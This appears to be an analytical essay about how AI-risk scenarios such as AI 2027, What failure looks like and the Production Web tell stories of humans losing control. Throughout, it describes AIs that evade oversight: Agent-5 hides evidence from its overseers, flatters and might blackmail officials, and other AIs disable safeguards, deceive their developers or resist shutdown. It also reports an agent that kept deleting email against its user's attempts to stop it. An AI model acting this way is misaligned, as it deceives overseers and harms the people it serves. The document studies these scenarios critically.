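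Marcus also thinks that concrete detail makes the scenario seem likelier than it is. He supposes that it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance, which makes the whole scenario's chance about one in 26 billion. That result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent, since 50 per cent each would give about one in 256, and 80 per cent about one in six. The developments also aren't independent, because an AI that can do research makes a better AI more likely. As Marcus himself says, a late development moves the timeline back. The scenario's dates would then be wrong, but people would still lose control in the same way.

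Marcus is less reliable on the plot. He complains that the scenario never considers cooperation with China, and he proposes an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. But in the slowdown ending, diplomats debate a "CERN for AI", though the two governments fail to agree on anything. Marcus was writing mainly about the darker ending, but even there American officials consider an arms control treaty.

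Marcus's more serious worry is the story's effect on readers. A thriller about a race with China may encourage the hawks on both sides, and a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2027 is good advertising for companies trying to raise money to build it. The writers insist that they are making a forecast and hope it doesn't come true, but this doesn't address his worry about what readers will do.

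AI 2027 defends its use of concrete detail. Its writers compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. They call the task impossible but still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for armies to rehearse a conflict over Taiwan. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. They argue that much of the project's value would have been lost if they had written only that a superintelligence would find some way to win, because specifying each move made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. This is a good reason to write a detailed scenario, but it mostly helps the writers learn. Readers get the finished story without the branches the writers explored and dropped.

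The writers also wanted people to disagree in public. Scott Alexander hoped the scenario would be detailed enough for readers to say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own. Lunt quotes him in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and calls the scenario's predictions way off. So that he can gloat at Christmas 2027 if he's right, Lunt also publishes his own predictions.

In July 2025, *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposted a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, so that Kokotajlo could comment on it. Buterin first summarises the two endings as utopia "from the US perspective" and annihilation from any perspective. That qualification is apt because the hopeful ending leaves the world under a government that the United States obviously controls. But even this careful summary leaves out the unanswered question of who rules.

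In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, returned to the story in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* The new scenario gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies then seemed to be competing for the lead. It departs from the slowdown ending at the point where OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. Like Critch's stories, it has a larger number of powerful actors, but its title still describes AIs that are trying to win.

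## Detailed scenarios that do without a villain

*AI 2027* introduces its antagonist after about two years of dated events. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025), another detailed scenario from the same year, ends with AI systems that still obey their owners. It follows real companies and governments year by year, with invented laws, election results and production figures. L Rudolf L wanted to make concrete guesses instead of "settling for banal generalities". In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander named him as a forerunner, though he thought *AI 2027* was more detailed.

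Readers usually learn from a story's villain what people stand to lose and why they failed to prevent it. Without a villain, the writer has to explain both in another way.

### Joe Smith's plumbing robots

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* mostly follows governments, companies and social classes, but it also describes an individual, Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona. In 2033, a new American law stops robotics companies from selling their services directly to households and offers loans to ordinary people who want to sell those services instead. Joe takes out a government loan and buys ten plumbing robots. The robots do the plumbing, and an AI handles the planning and the accounts. Joe "doesn't do much", but he officially owns a small business, so nobody can call him a welfare recipient.

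Joe is easier to picture than the managers in Critch's Production Web because he is still in the story after his work has gone. His position is also fragile, because plumbing robots are much alike and he can make a profit only if local officials keep most competitors out. Licence holders therefore work to influence the officials and the local culture.

Richer people in the scenario want status, and some want whole planets for their children to govern. The American and Chinese governments each want to stop the other from winning the race to build robots. People who would rather not compete become irrelevant, and others take their place.

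In L Rudolf L's scenario, robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people by 2040, or roughly 500 workers for every person. Christiano had imagined ten bad employees per person, but L Rudolf L's robots do what their owners tell them.

Two assumptions keep the AIs from becoming adversaries. The first is that by 2027, developers know how to train a model that will let them change its goals later. Two readers took this passage as more or less a claim that "corrigibility is solved" (corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it). One of them thought this plausible but wanted to hear the reasoning, because a model might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. The second assumption is that a rogue AI would have to compete with many people and businesses that already use AI, and would struggle to defeat them all. A reader objected that a smarter system would still find plenty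 left to take.

A detailed scenario can evidently do without an AI villain if it assumes that people have solved the alignment problem. That is a large assumption, but it lets readers see how much competition could do by itself. This is harder to see in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 and its successors also drive events.

### Cruel rulers and an empty battlefield

The scenario does have human villains. By the mid-2030s, surveillance and cheap military drones have removed the threat of rebellion in many poorer countries, and their rulers no longer need anyone's work. North Korea's government lets a large part of the population starve and sterilises the rest by force, except for about 10,000 senior officials. Some dictators torment their subjects for amusement.

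These passages, among the most vivid in the scenario, illustrate the danger of a government that no longer needs its citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues described only in general terms. But the dictators take advantage of the wider loss of control rather than cause it, and people in countries without a dictator lose control as well.

The nearest thing to a turning point comes in 2037, when the United States and China launch high-speed weapons at each other's unstaffed factories on Mars. While the weapons are still accelerating, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries. The weapons cut their engines early, miss Mars and fly off into interstellar space. AIs have negotiated the largest territorial settlement in history, but nobody has died, and the people in the story have no particular reason to see it as a loss.

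L Rudolf L stops giving dates after 2040 and turns from narrating events to explaining them. "A thousand people go to a thousand AIs" with instructions, he writes, and the AIs obey. Some of the results bring more power than others, and the patterns behind those results reinforce themselves over time. After enough rounds, the outcome is mostly "the solution to the equation: what propagates fastest?" Human wishes still influence it a little.

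The scenario describes fifteen years of model releases and election results in detail, but it tells the loss of control itself as a parable, in which the thousand people have no names and readers never learn what they asked for. Its author didn't need an adversary to write the detailed part, though he dropped the detail at the point where an adversary would have been most useful to him.

Readers can still say what people have lost. Owners see their wealth and power grow but no longer understand what their companies are doing. Governments treat spending on their own citizens like foreign aid, which has moral support but no powerful group to defend it, so politicians keep trying to cut it.

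The scenario also gives most people a believable reason not to stop this. Owners are content with the rising numbers, and ordinary people could not dismantle the AI bureaucracies even if they tried. Each superpower also fears what the other would do if it paused. But all of them have obedient and extremely capable advisers, which makes their inaction harder to explain. One reader asked why people would need to understand the world at all if their AIs were fully helpful. Christiano had raised a similar question about the Production Web, asking why an aligned chief executive wouldn't warn the board.

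The parable gives a partial answer. Even if each AI served its owner faithfully, owners who devoted resources to keeping people in charge might lose ground to those who didn't. Another reader doubted that they would lose much, because growing slightly faster than everyone else usually brings only a slight advantage. L Rudolf L called this a good point, but replied that more intelligence would make competition tighter and leave less to spare. He also saw a plausible case for the opposite ending, in which whoever is in charge settles the future permanently. The reader answered that preserving human values would take only a tiny share of such an economy's resources.

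The same reader wanted to add a takeover, and expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to have replaced the American government by then because they would control the robots. L Rudolf L disagreed because he thought politicians were good at recognising a serious threat to their power. Given that view, it is a little surprising that the politicians in his scenario don't notice how many of their decisions they have handed to AI. Perhaps they watch for rivals and don't think of an adviser with no ambitions as a rival.

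He thought his future would have been worse if its elites had seen themselves differently. American leaders in the story see themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders see themselves as guardians of a civilisation. He compared this to a history of the British campaign against slavery, which traces much of the early opposition to the belief that slavery was an insult to a liberal people. After what happens in North Korea, the Chinese Communist Party commits to ensuring that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese, with a decent income and the freedom to have children. A reader thought this was not a bad idea, and that people should ask for such guarantees now, while they are easier to get.

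### Everyone's hands are tied

*Catastrophe through Chaos*, an early 2025 post by a member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes catastrophe to confusion rather than to a villain. The writer had expected something like Christiano's *What failure looks like*, with AI scheming playing a larger part from earlier on, but came to expect a mess in which it is "much harder to point to a single clear thing that went wrong".

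The mess arises because people can align AI well enough to gain a great advantage from it but don't know how to align a superintelligence, which is between six months and three years away. At least three companies are within six months of one another. The military partly controls them, and neither side is sure who is responsible for what. Most politicians treat AI as just another technology. The public knows that something enormous is happening but can't do much about it.

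The AI systems in this story do scheme. They try to switch off safeguards that get in their way, and they deceive their users and developers. When developers have to explain why they still use these systems, they admit this but add that the AIs are "also really good at coding". The joke makes the AIs seem like gifted but unreliable colleagues rather than villains. It also makes the developers' inaction believable, because the early systems do more good than harm.

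The writer lists five ways this could end in catastrophe: a war, mass harm caused by a country or by a malicious group using AI, perhaps with a new pandemic, or a seizure of power by a company, a country or an AI. All except the war require a person or system that decides to do harm or take control, and confusion explains only why nobody can prevent it. The writer avoids a main villain by not choosing among the five.

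For the same reason, readers can't tell what people lose. People might die in a pandemic or live on under the rule of one company. The writer called the scenario unsatisfying and admitted having no good answer when asked for the exact story.

The post is much better at explaining why nobody stops the race. Each actor faces bad incentives and has another actor to blame. The writer expects that the history books, if anyone survives to read them, will contain excuses such as "my hands were bound because the other country was racing", and that some of these excuses would be true.

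One reader pointed out that the scenario assumes, without saying so, that there is no earlier "warning shot", an accident bad enough to change how people treat AI. The writer replied that by that stage even severe loss of life would look small compared with the benefits. The reader thought a single incident in which misaligned AI killed dozens of people would be enough to raise the alarm, but wasn't sure what would follow. The reader said French voters have always thought nuclear accidents small compared with the benefits of nuclear power, while Italian and German voters have thought the opposite. If countries' reactions to an AI accident differed this much, the alarm might not help much, because the frightened countries would slow down and the others would carry on.

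### An election that an AI wins

Another reader of *Catastrophe through Chaos* posted a "random story" below it that begins without a villain and ends with the conquest of the world. In 2030, robots become cheap and millions of people lose their jobs. The government pays everyone a basic income, but people feel like beggars and want their work back. The government then bans automation, but the jobs don't return. Businesses secretly send work to AI systems abroad, much as students cheat in exams with ChatGPT. Soon everybody is breaking the ban, and enforcement is ineffective.

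Once the ban has ended, people quarrel over who deserves a larger payment, and many decide they would rather have their favourite AI in charge. Volunteers stand for office on its behalf and let it speak for them in debates. Their slogan is "If you replace us with AI, we'll replace you with AI!" They win, and half the country celebrates the end of human power.

Up to this point, the story passes both tests better than the longer scenarios do. People lose their government on election day, and nobody stops it because so many want it. Anger explains why people let this happen, as comfort does in *AI 2027*, and it seems at least as believable, since voters often choose something untried because they dislike what they have.

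The AI then begins to act for itself. It orders the company that makes the public's AI to supply that AI with better arguments for AI and worse ones against. Later the leader replaces itself with a newer version that has the same bias, and this version really believes that human opinions matter little. It takes direct control of the robot army, grants AIs equal rights and invades other countries. Finally it hands power to a still newer AI, which seems perfect to it, and black dust covers the land.

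The story does not need an AI with a secret plan from the start, because each step follows from a bias that an earlier leader put into the AI. But people do almost nothing after the election. They are "shocked and stunned", and drones chase down the few who rebel. The AI makes nearly all the remaining decisions, so the rest of the story has to follow its goals.

### Foolish defenders

In March 2026, Ihor Kendiukhov argued in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that the AI in so many scenarios has to be brilliant because their writers assume it must beat people who defend themselves reasonably well. He suspected that many of these stories, including *AI 2027*, were meant to persuade readers who doubt that AI could defeat competent people. He thought Christiano and Critch had come closer to a story about incompetence, but had not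 made it their subject.

Christiano had tried to explain years of inaction without assuming that people are stupid. Kendiukhov thinks it is realistic to assume that they are, and gives examples. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the reward in a training run. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and found out only when the run was over. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email. It started deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

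In each of these stories, a person makes a mistake and somebody notices it, which is hard to include in a gradual account. People also recover in each story, so a writer describing a permanent loss of control has to explain why people keep making such mistakes until one is irreversible.

Kendiukhov's main example still has an adversary. AI systems with plainly bad goals, only slightly more capable than people, work with human sympathisers on a supervirus. Their progress is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs and forums, but it worries only people without power, while those in power are busy. The systems don't need to be geniuses, because they face "an opponent who keeps forgetting the rules".

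Some of his shorter suggestions would make better scenes for a story without a villain. In one, a ministry calls a laboratory and tells it to turn off its safety filter because the filter is hurting industry. In another, a company leaves out an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2 per cent. Readers would understand both motives immediately, and nobody in either scene has to want a catastrophe.

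*Slopworld 2035* is an extremely low-competence scenario, a kind that Kendiukhov wrote didn't seem to exist. In it, an AI "dumber than us" disempowers and destroys people, helped by hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism. The AI brings mediocrity and stagnation instead of the abundance in other stories. A commenter also questioned the description of *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo himself doesn't consider its American government competent. In that scenario, the President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop, which supports the commenter's view.

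Incompetence is an almost too easy explanation for why nobody stopped the loss of control. A writer can get past any obstacle by having someone do something foolish, and readers then can't tell which mistakes mattered. Incompetence can also prevent the catastrophe, as it does in a future described by one reader of Kendiukhov's post. In that future, AI gets good at hacking and fraud but can't write secure code. A million machine-learning papers appear every day, nearly all of them worthless, and engineers no longer know which chip designs they can trust. People return to paper and ink, and factories mostly stop making chips. AI development more or less stops too, because it depended on many things working properly. People lose the internet but keep control of most other things.

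## Why the takeover plot comes back

L Rudolf L described fifteen years of events in detail without an AI villain. But Critch added armed drones when he retold the Production Web day by day, Christiano's 2021 story ends in a seizure of power, and *AI 2027* has a villain in Agent-4. These stories differ from the gradual ones even in the individual sentences that describe what people have lost.

### Who acts when people lose

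Halliday used transitivity analysis to identify who acts in each clause of a novel, and on whom. The table does the same for one passage from each of the four texts: the paragraph in which Christiano describes the result of Part I as "going out with a whimper", the last two paragraphs of Production Web version 1a, the paragraph of "Gradual Disempowerment" that compares people to cattle, and the paragraph of *AI 2027* in which Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. The last row adds a second passage from *AI 2027*, set a year earlier, in which people realise that they are obsolete.

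The counts are this report's own and cover only main clauses. A verb that shares its subject with the verb before it counts as a separate clause, and robots count as AI systems.

| Passage | Main clauses | Subject: people | Subject: AI systems | Subject: institutions | Subject: abstractions and things | Subject acts on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
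| Production Web, version 1a | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Kulveit and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *AI 2027*, the killing in 2030 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *AI 2027*, obsolescence in 2029 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The sample is only 30 clauses, and another reader might sort a few of them differently, but the largest difference would remain. AI systems are the subject of six of the eight clauses about the killing and of none in the other passages. The AI releases biological weapons, lets them infect almost everyone and triggers them with a spray, and robots then scan the victims' brains. Only two of these clauses count as acting on people, because in the others the AI acts on the weapons.

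Critch's passage has only one clause in which anyone does something to people, and it is an odd one. In it, less and less of what the companies do ends up benefiting humanity, so all they do to people is help them a little less.

People are no more active in *AI 2027* than in the gradual texts. Across the first four passages, they are the subject of seven clauses. They describe the result, lose an ability (twice), realise something, become subjects of economic forces, are dead, and fall victim to drones. They never do anything to anyone else. In the 2029 passage they mostly relax, collect their income and pretend to work. That passage resembles the gradual texts far more than it resembles the passage about the killing, although the same team wrote both, so the event described seems to affect the narration more than the writers' style does.

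The gradual passages contain actors, but not as the subjects of main clauses. Critch puts the companies that have been "trading and optimizing" in a subordinate clause. Christiano writes that human reasoning can't compete with "manipulation and deception", nouns that leave out who does this and to whom. Kulveit and colleagues mention the systems that feed and house the cattle in an aside between dashes. A writer who expands one of these passages into a scene has to decide who is manipulating whom, and the obvious choice of manipulator is an AI.

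### A cardboard bully

Readers may also supply an adversary where the writer left one out. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to three groups of female undergraduates.

The first group of 34 students was asked only to write down what happened. One student described the events almost entirely in geometric terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, usually people and in two cases birds.

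Heider and Simmel told the second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar. Half of the group said two men were fighting over a woman. Students generally called the triangle a bully even when they thought the smaller shapes had started the fight by teasing it.

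Heider and Simmel used a few "anthropomorphic" words to describe their own film because purely geometrical terms would have been too complicated. People who write about AI also describe things without intentions as if they had them. Critch and Christiano wrote of competition that doesn't "care" and of forces "wresting" control. The same habit could explain why Kulveit's listeners confused gradual disempowerment with influence-seeking AI.

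Matthews's Vox article about *What failure looks like* counts against the idea that readers reliably see hostile intentions in these scenarios, because he mistook the power-seeking AI of Part II for machines that give persuasive advice.

The third group's answers also show how little this habit determines the story people tell. Heider and Simmel showed 44 students the film backwards, and all but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The large triangle is no longer a bully in the three stories that Heider and Simmel print. In one it is a man struggling with Fate, in another a prisoner who escapes his executioner, and in the third a father who hardly fights back when his wife attacks him. A tendency to see intentions can therefore explain why an economy might seem to want something, but not why it would seem to want to seize power.

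The film was also easy to read as a story because it had three characters and a fight. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) studied the limits of this kind of storytelling using cartoons with three to nine items. The Production Web includes most of the companies in several industries, and few readers could follow them as separate characters.

### Detail and motive

An adversary may also come back because writers add detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true but can make it feel more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, studied this error and called it the conjunction fallacy. People commit it when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

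In one experiment, in October 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, who had won his fifth Wimbledon title that year, would reach the final again in 1981. The participants ranked several outcomes by likelihood, including that Borg would lose the first set and that he would lose the first set but win the match. Whenever the longer prediction comes true, the shorter one does too, so the longer one can't be more likely. But 72 per cent of the participants ranked the longer one higher, apparently because they expected Borg to win.

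Knowing the subject doesn't prevent the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors about patients' symptoms, an average of 91 per cent made the same kind of mistake. A group of doctors who discussed their answers afterwards seemed surprised and dismayed.

The conjunction fallacy matters most for scenarios when the added detail explains the event. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of those without statistical training, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Age helps to explain heart attacks. When the researchers made the person over 55 a different, unrelated man, the proportion fell to 29 per cent. They also illustrated the error with a problem in which a businessman might have killed one of his employees, and the added detail was a motive.

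An AI adversary gives the story a motive. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills people because it wants their land. This can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, because every future in which an AI kills everyone for their land is also one in which everyone dies. But the motive may make it feel more likely.

*AI 2027* fits this explanation well, since it is the most detailed of the four texts and has the most fully developed adversary. Part II of *What failure looks like* doesn't fit, because it has an adversary but so little detail that Ngo found it too vague to assess. Neither does L Rudolf L's scenario, which has plenty of detail but obedient AIs. A detailed scenario does need actors, but they can be plumbers or ministers rather than hostile AIs. The experiments also measured how people judge predictions, not why writers choose one plot over another.

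Wei Dai raised a related worry in a comment under *What failure looks like*. He thought AI could go wrong in so many separate ways that even a story as broad as Christiano's might not cover most of the risk. He listed five further possibilities. In one, AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane. In another, groups of people settle the universe with help from their AIs and each build their own utopia, some of which are terrible.

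Christiano replied that two of the five would worsen the dangers he had described, and that the other three were different problems. He wanted to show what failure looks like when things are otherwise fairly normal. People who doubted that AI would advance suddenly, for instance, would then have to say whether they also doubted there was any risk.

Wei Dai still worried that readers of a vivid story about one risk could easily get it "stuck in their mind" and conclude that this risk was the main or only danger, unless the writer strongly emphasized that there were many others. Dai himself had missed the sentence in which Christiano limited his claim to failures of intent alignment, partly because a bug on the site where he read the post had garbled its formatting.

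*AI 2027* says it depicts one of many possible futures, and it includes a second ending. But both endings include Agent-4, so a reader who remembers both will still remember a scheming AI. Wei Dai's list is more varied, and only two of his five possibilities end with an AI seizing power. One of those two is told in a single sentence, which suggests that a takeover doesn't need much detail to seem like the natural ending. In it, some countries let a single AI control their whole economy to stay competitive, and the AI eventually turns on humanity.

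### A missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested these ideas about readers on AI scenarios. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given some people a gradual story and others a sudden one and compared their reactions. The evidence about readers of the four texts comes from comments, reviews and a few anecdotes, mostly from people who already follow the debate.

Critch has written much of the material for such an experiment in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Versions 1a and 1d of the Production Web story end with the same sentence, but only 1d includes drones that threaten political leaders. Researchers could give each version to a different group and ask how likely the story was, who was responsible and what people should have done.

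If a motive makes a catastrophe more convincing, readers should find version 1d more likely than version 1a. If readers supply intentions themselves, those who read version 1a should also name a culprit when they retell it a week later. The versions also differ in speed, so the researchers would have to edit one to separate the effect of the drones from the effect of speed.

### What the writers expect

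The writers may include a takeover simply because they think it would happen. *AI 2027* says that its racing ending follows what seemed most plausible. Christiano conceded to Shulman that a robot takeover would follow soon after Part I. In his talk on how misalignment could lead to takeover, Christiano said that his listeners could cut almost everything he said and still be left with some risk. He evidently doesn't think a takeover depends on one particular plot.

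Critch fits this explanation less well. He thought competition between cultures was considerably more likely to cause extinction than a takeover by a single power. The three DAOs in version 1d are rivals, so the story doesn't contradict his estimate, but the estimate doesn't explain why he gave them armed drones. L Rudolf L expected a rogue AI to struggle against everyone else's AIs, and he didn't include a takeover.

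What writers expect also doesn't determine where they end the story, since Christiano deliberately ended Part I before the takeover he expected.

A sincere best guess can also mislead, particularly if the writer makes it one step at a time, as the *AI 2027* team did. Suppose an arms race has a 60 per cent chance and cooperation has a 40 per cent chance. An arms race leads to a takeover 55 per cent of the time and to a gradual loss of control without one 45 per cent of the time. Cooperation always leads to a gradual loss. A writer who picks the more likely outcome at each step will describe a takeover, even though a gradual loss has a 67 per cent chance overall.

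A writer who picks the likeliest next step each time will choose the arms race and then the takeover. In this invented example, the two together have a 33 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.55), while the gradual loss has a 67 per cent chance but never appears in the story. The *AI 2027* team rewrote its draft and explored other branches, which should help to catch such mistakes. But a writer who has just finished the arms race chapter will naturally find a takeover the most plausible next step.

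### One opponent for every obstacle

A story about losing control also has to explain why nobody prevents it, and a gradual story has to do this separately for everyone who could. Version 1c of the Production Web needs different reasons why regulators, courts, boards and governments don't stop it, and a sceptical reader who doubts any one of those reasons can stop believing the story. A takeover plot can use one explanation for all these groups, because an AI that wants to stay in power has a reason to defeat anyone who might interfere.

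In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does much to keep humans from intervening. It knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee call a halt, and it "makes sure such evidence never appears". In its advice, it arguably plays down the case for anything against its interests. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official if it is sure that nobody will find out. Some of the people who still distrust it mellow after long conversations with it, because it is "so darn lovable and wise".

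Of the four explanations, the need to explain why people don't act is the best supported, because it also accounts for when the adversary appears. Christiano turned to influence-seeking AI right after Part I, which describes failed attempts at repair. In his 2021 story and in Critch's version 1d, force appears where people might still interfere. Neither a habit of seeing intentions nor a taste for detail would produce this pattern. A belief that takeover is likely might produce it, because a real AI would also use force when people got in its way. That makes this belief hard to separate from the need to explain inaction.

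Kulveit and colleagues are the clearest exception. They attribute the inaction to feedback between the economy, culture and the state, without an opponent. L Rudolf L attributes it to rivalry and contentment. Both explanations take longer to set out than an opponent does, and readers have disputed them.

Even *AI 2027* gives ordinary reasons for the committee's inaction. It describes how well Agent-5 manages the committee, then immediately adds that this isn't a particularly difficult job. The members decided months ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. Even if Agent-5 did nothing, the committee would probably let the project continue.

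After watching Agent-5 hide the evidence, a reader may not ask whether the committee would have listened to an honest AI.

### The case for the Terminator

Some people think it is a mistake to avoid the takeover plot. In 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, the film series in which an AI called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. She called the idea of robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" ridiculous. The pseudonymous blogger skluug, who claimed no relevant expertise, disagreed in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022). skluug thought the films were popular for the same reason that the danger was real: people may build AI that is more powerful than they are, and it may not share their goals.

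skluug also pointed out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when they panic and try to switch it off. Many AI safety researchers worry about exactly this, an AI that attacks people because they might get in its way.

On this view, people deny that AI risk resembles *Terminator* mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. skluug thought this was dishonest and likely to backfire, because an audience that is told the two are nothing alike, and then hears about machines that kill everyone, will wonder whether it has misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. skluug later softened the charge of dishonesty, accepting that whether two things are alike is largely a matter of judgment.

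One of skluug's examples was Matthews's article, which misread Christiano's Part II. A commenter under the essay, apparently Matthews, thanked skluug for the correction and admitted not having seen *Terminator* in a while.

skluug also saw a missed opportunity. Films can build support for dealing with a real danger, and the philosopher Toby Ord had described how this happened with asteroids. Astronomers saw a comet hit Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out, and work on asteroid defence gained support from both American parties around the same time.

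Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper on the podcast, came to agree with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on Slow Boring. He had seen the films dozens of times and thought they were a good way to start discussing AI risk. But he suspected most people who saw them 20 years ago mainly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights.

skluug's argument works well against a writer who expects a takeover and leaves it out. Shulman had made much the same complaint about Christiano's wording. It works less well against L Rudolf L, whose AIs still do what their owners want when people lose control. Comparing his scenario to *Terminator* would give readers a false idea of it. A takeover plot is candid only if the writer thinks that a takeover is what will happen.

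*Terminator* also includes a short handover of control. In the lines that skluug quotes from the second film, a funding bill for Skynet passes, the system goes online, and "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense." Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after it goes online, and people try to switch it off only then. Somebody must have decided to remove those human decisions, presumably for reasons that seemed good at the time, but the line is in the passive and the story moves straight on to the war. If Yglesias is right about what people remember, a writer who mentions *Terminator* will convey the ending quickly but will still have to explain how Skynet came to control the weapons.
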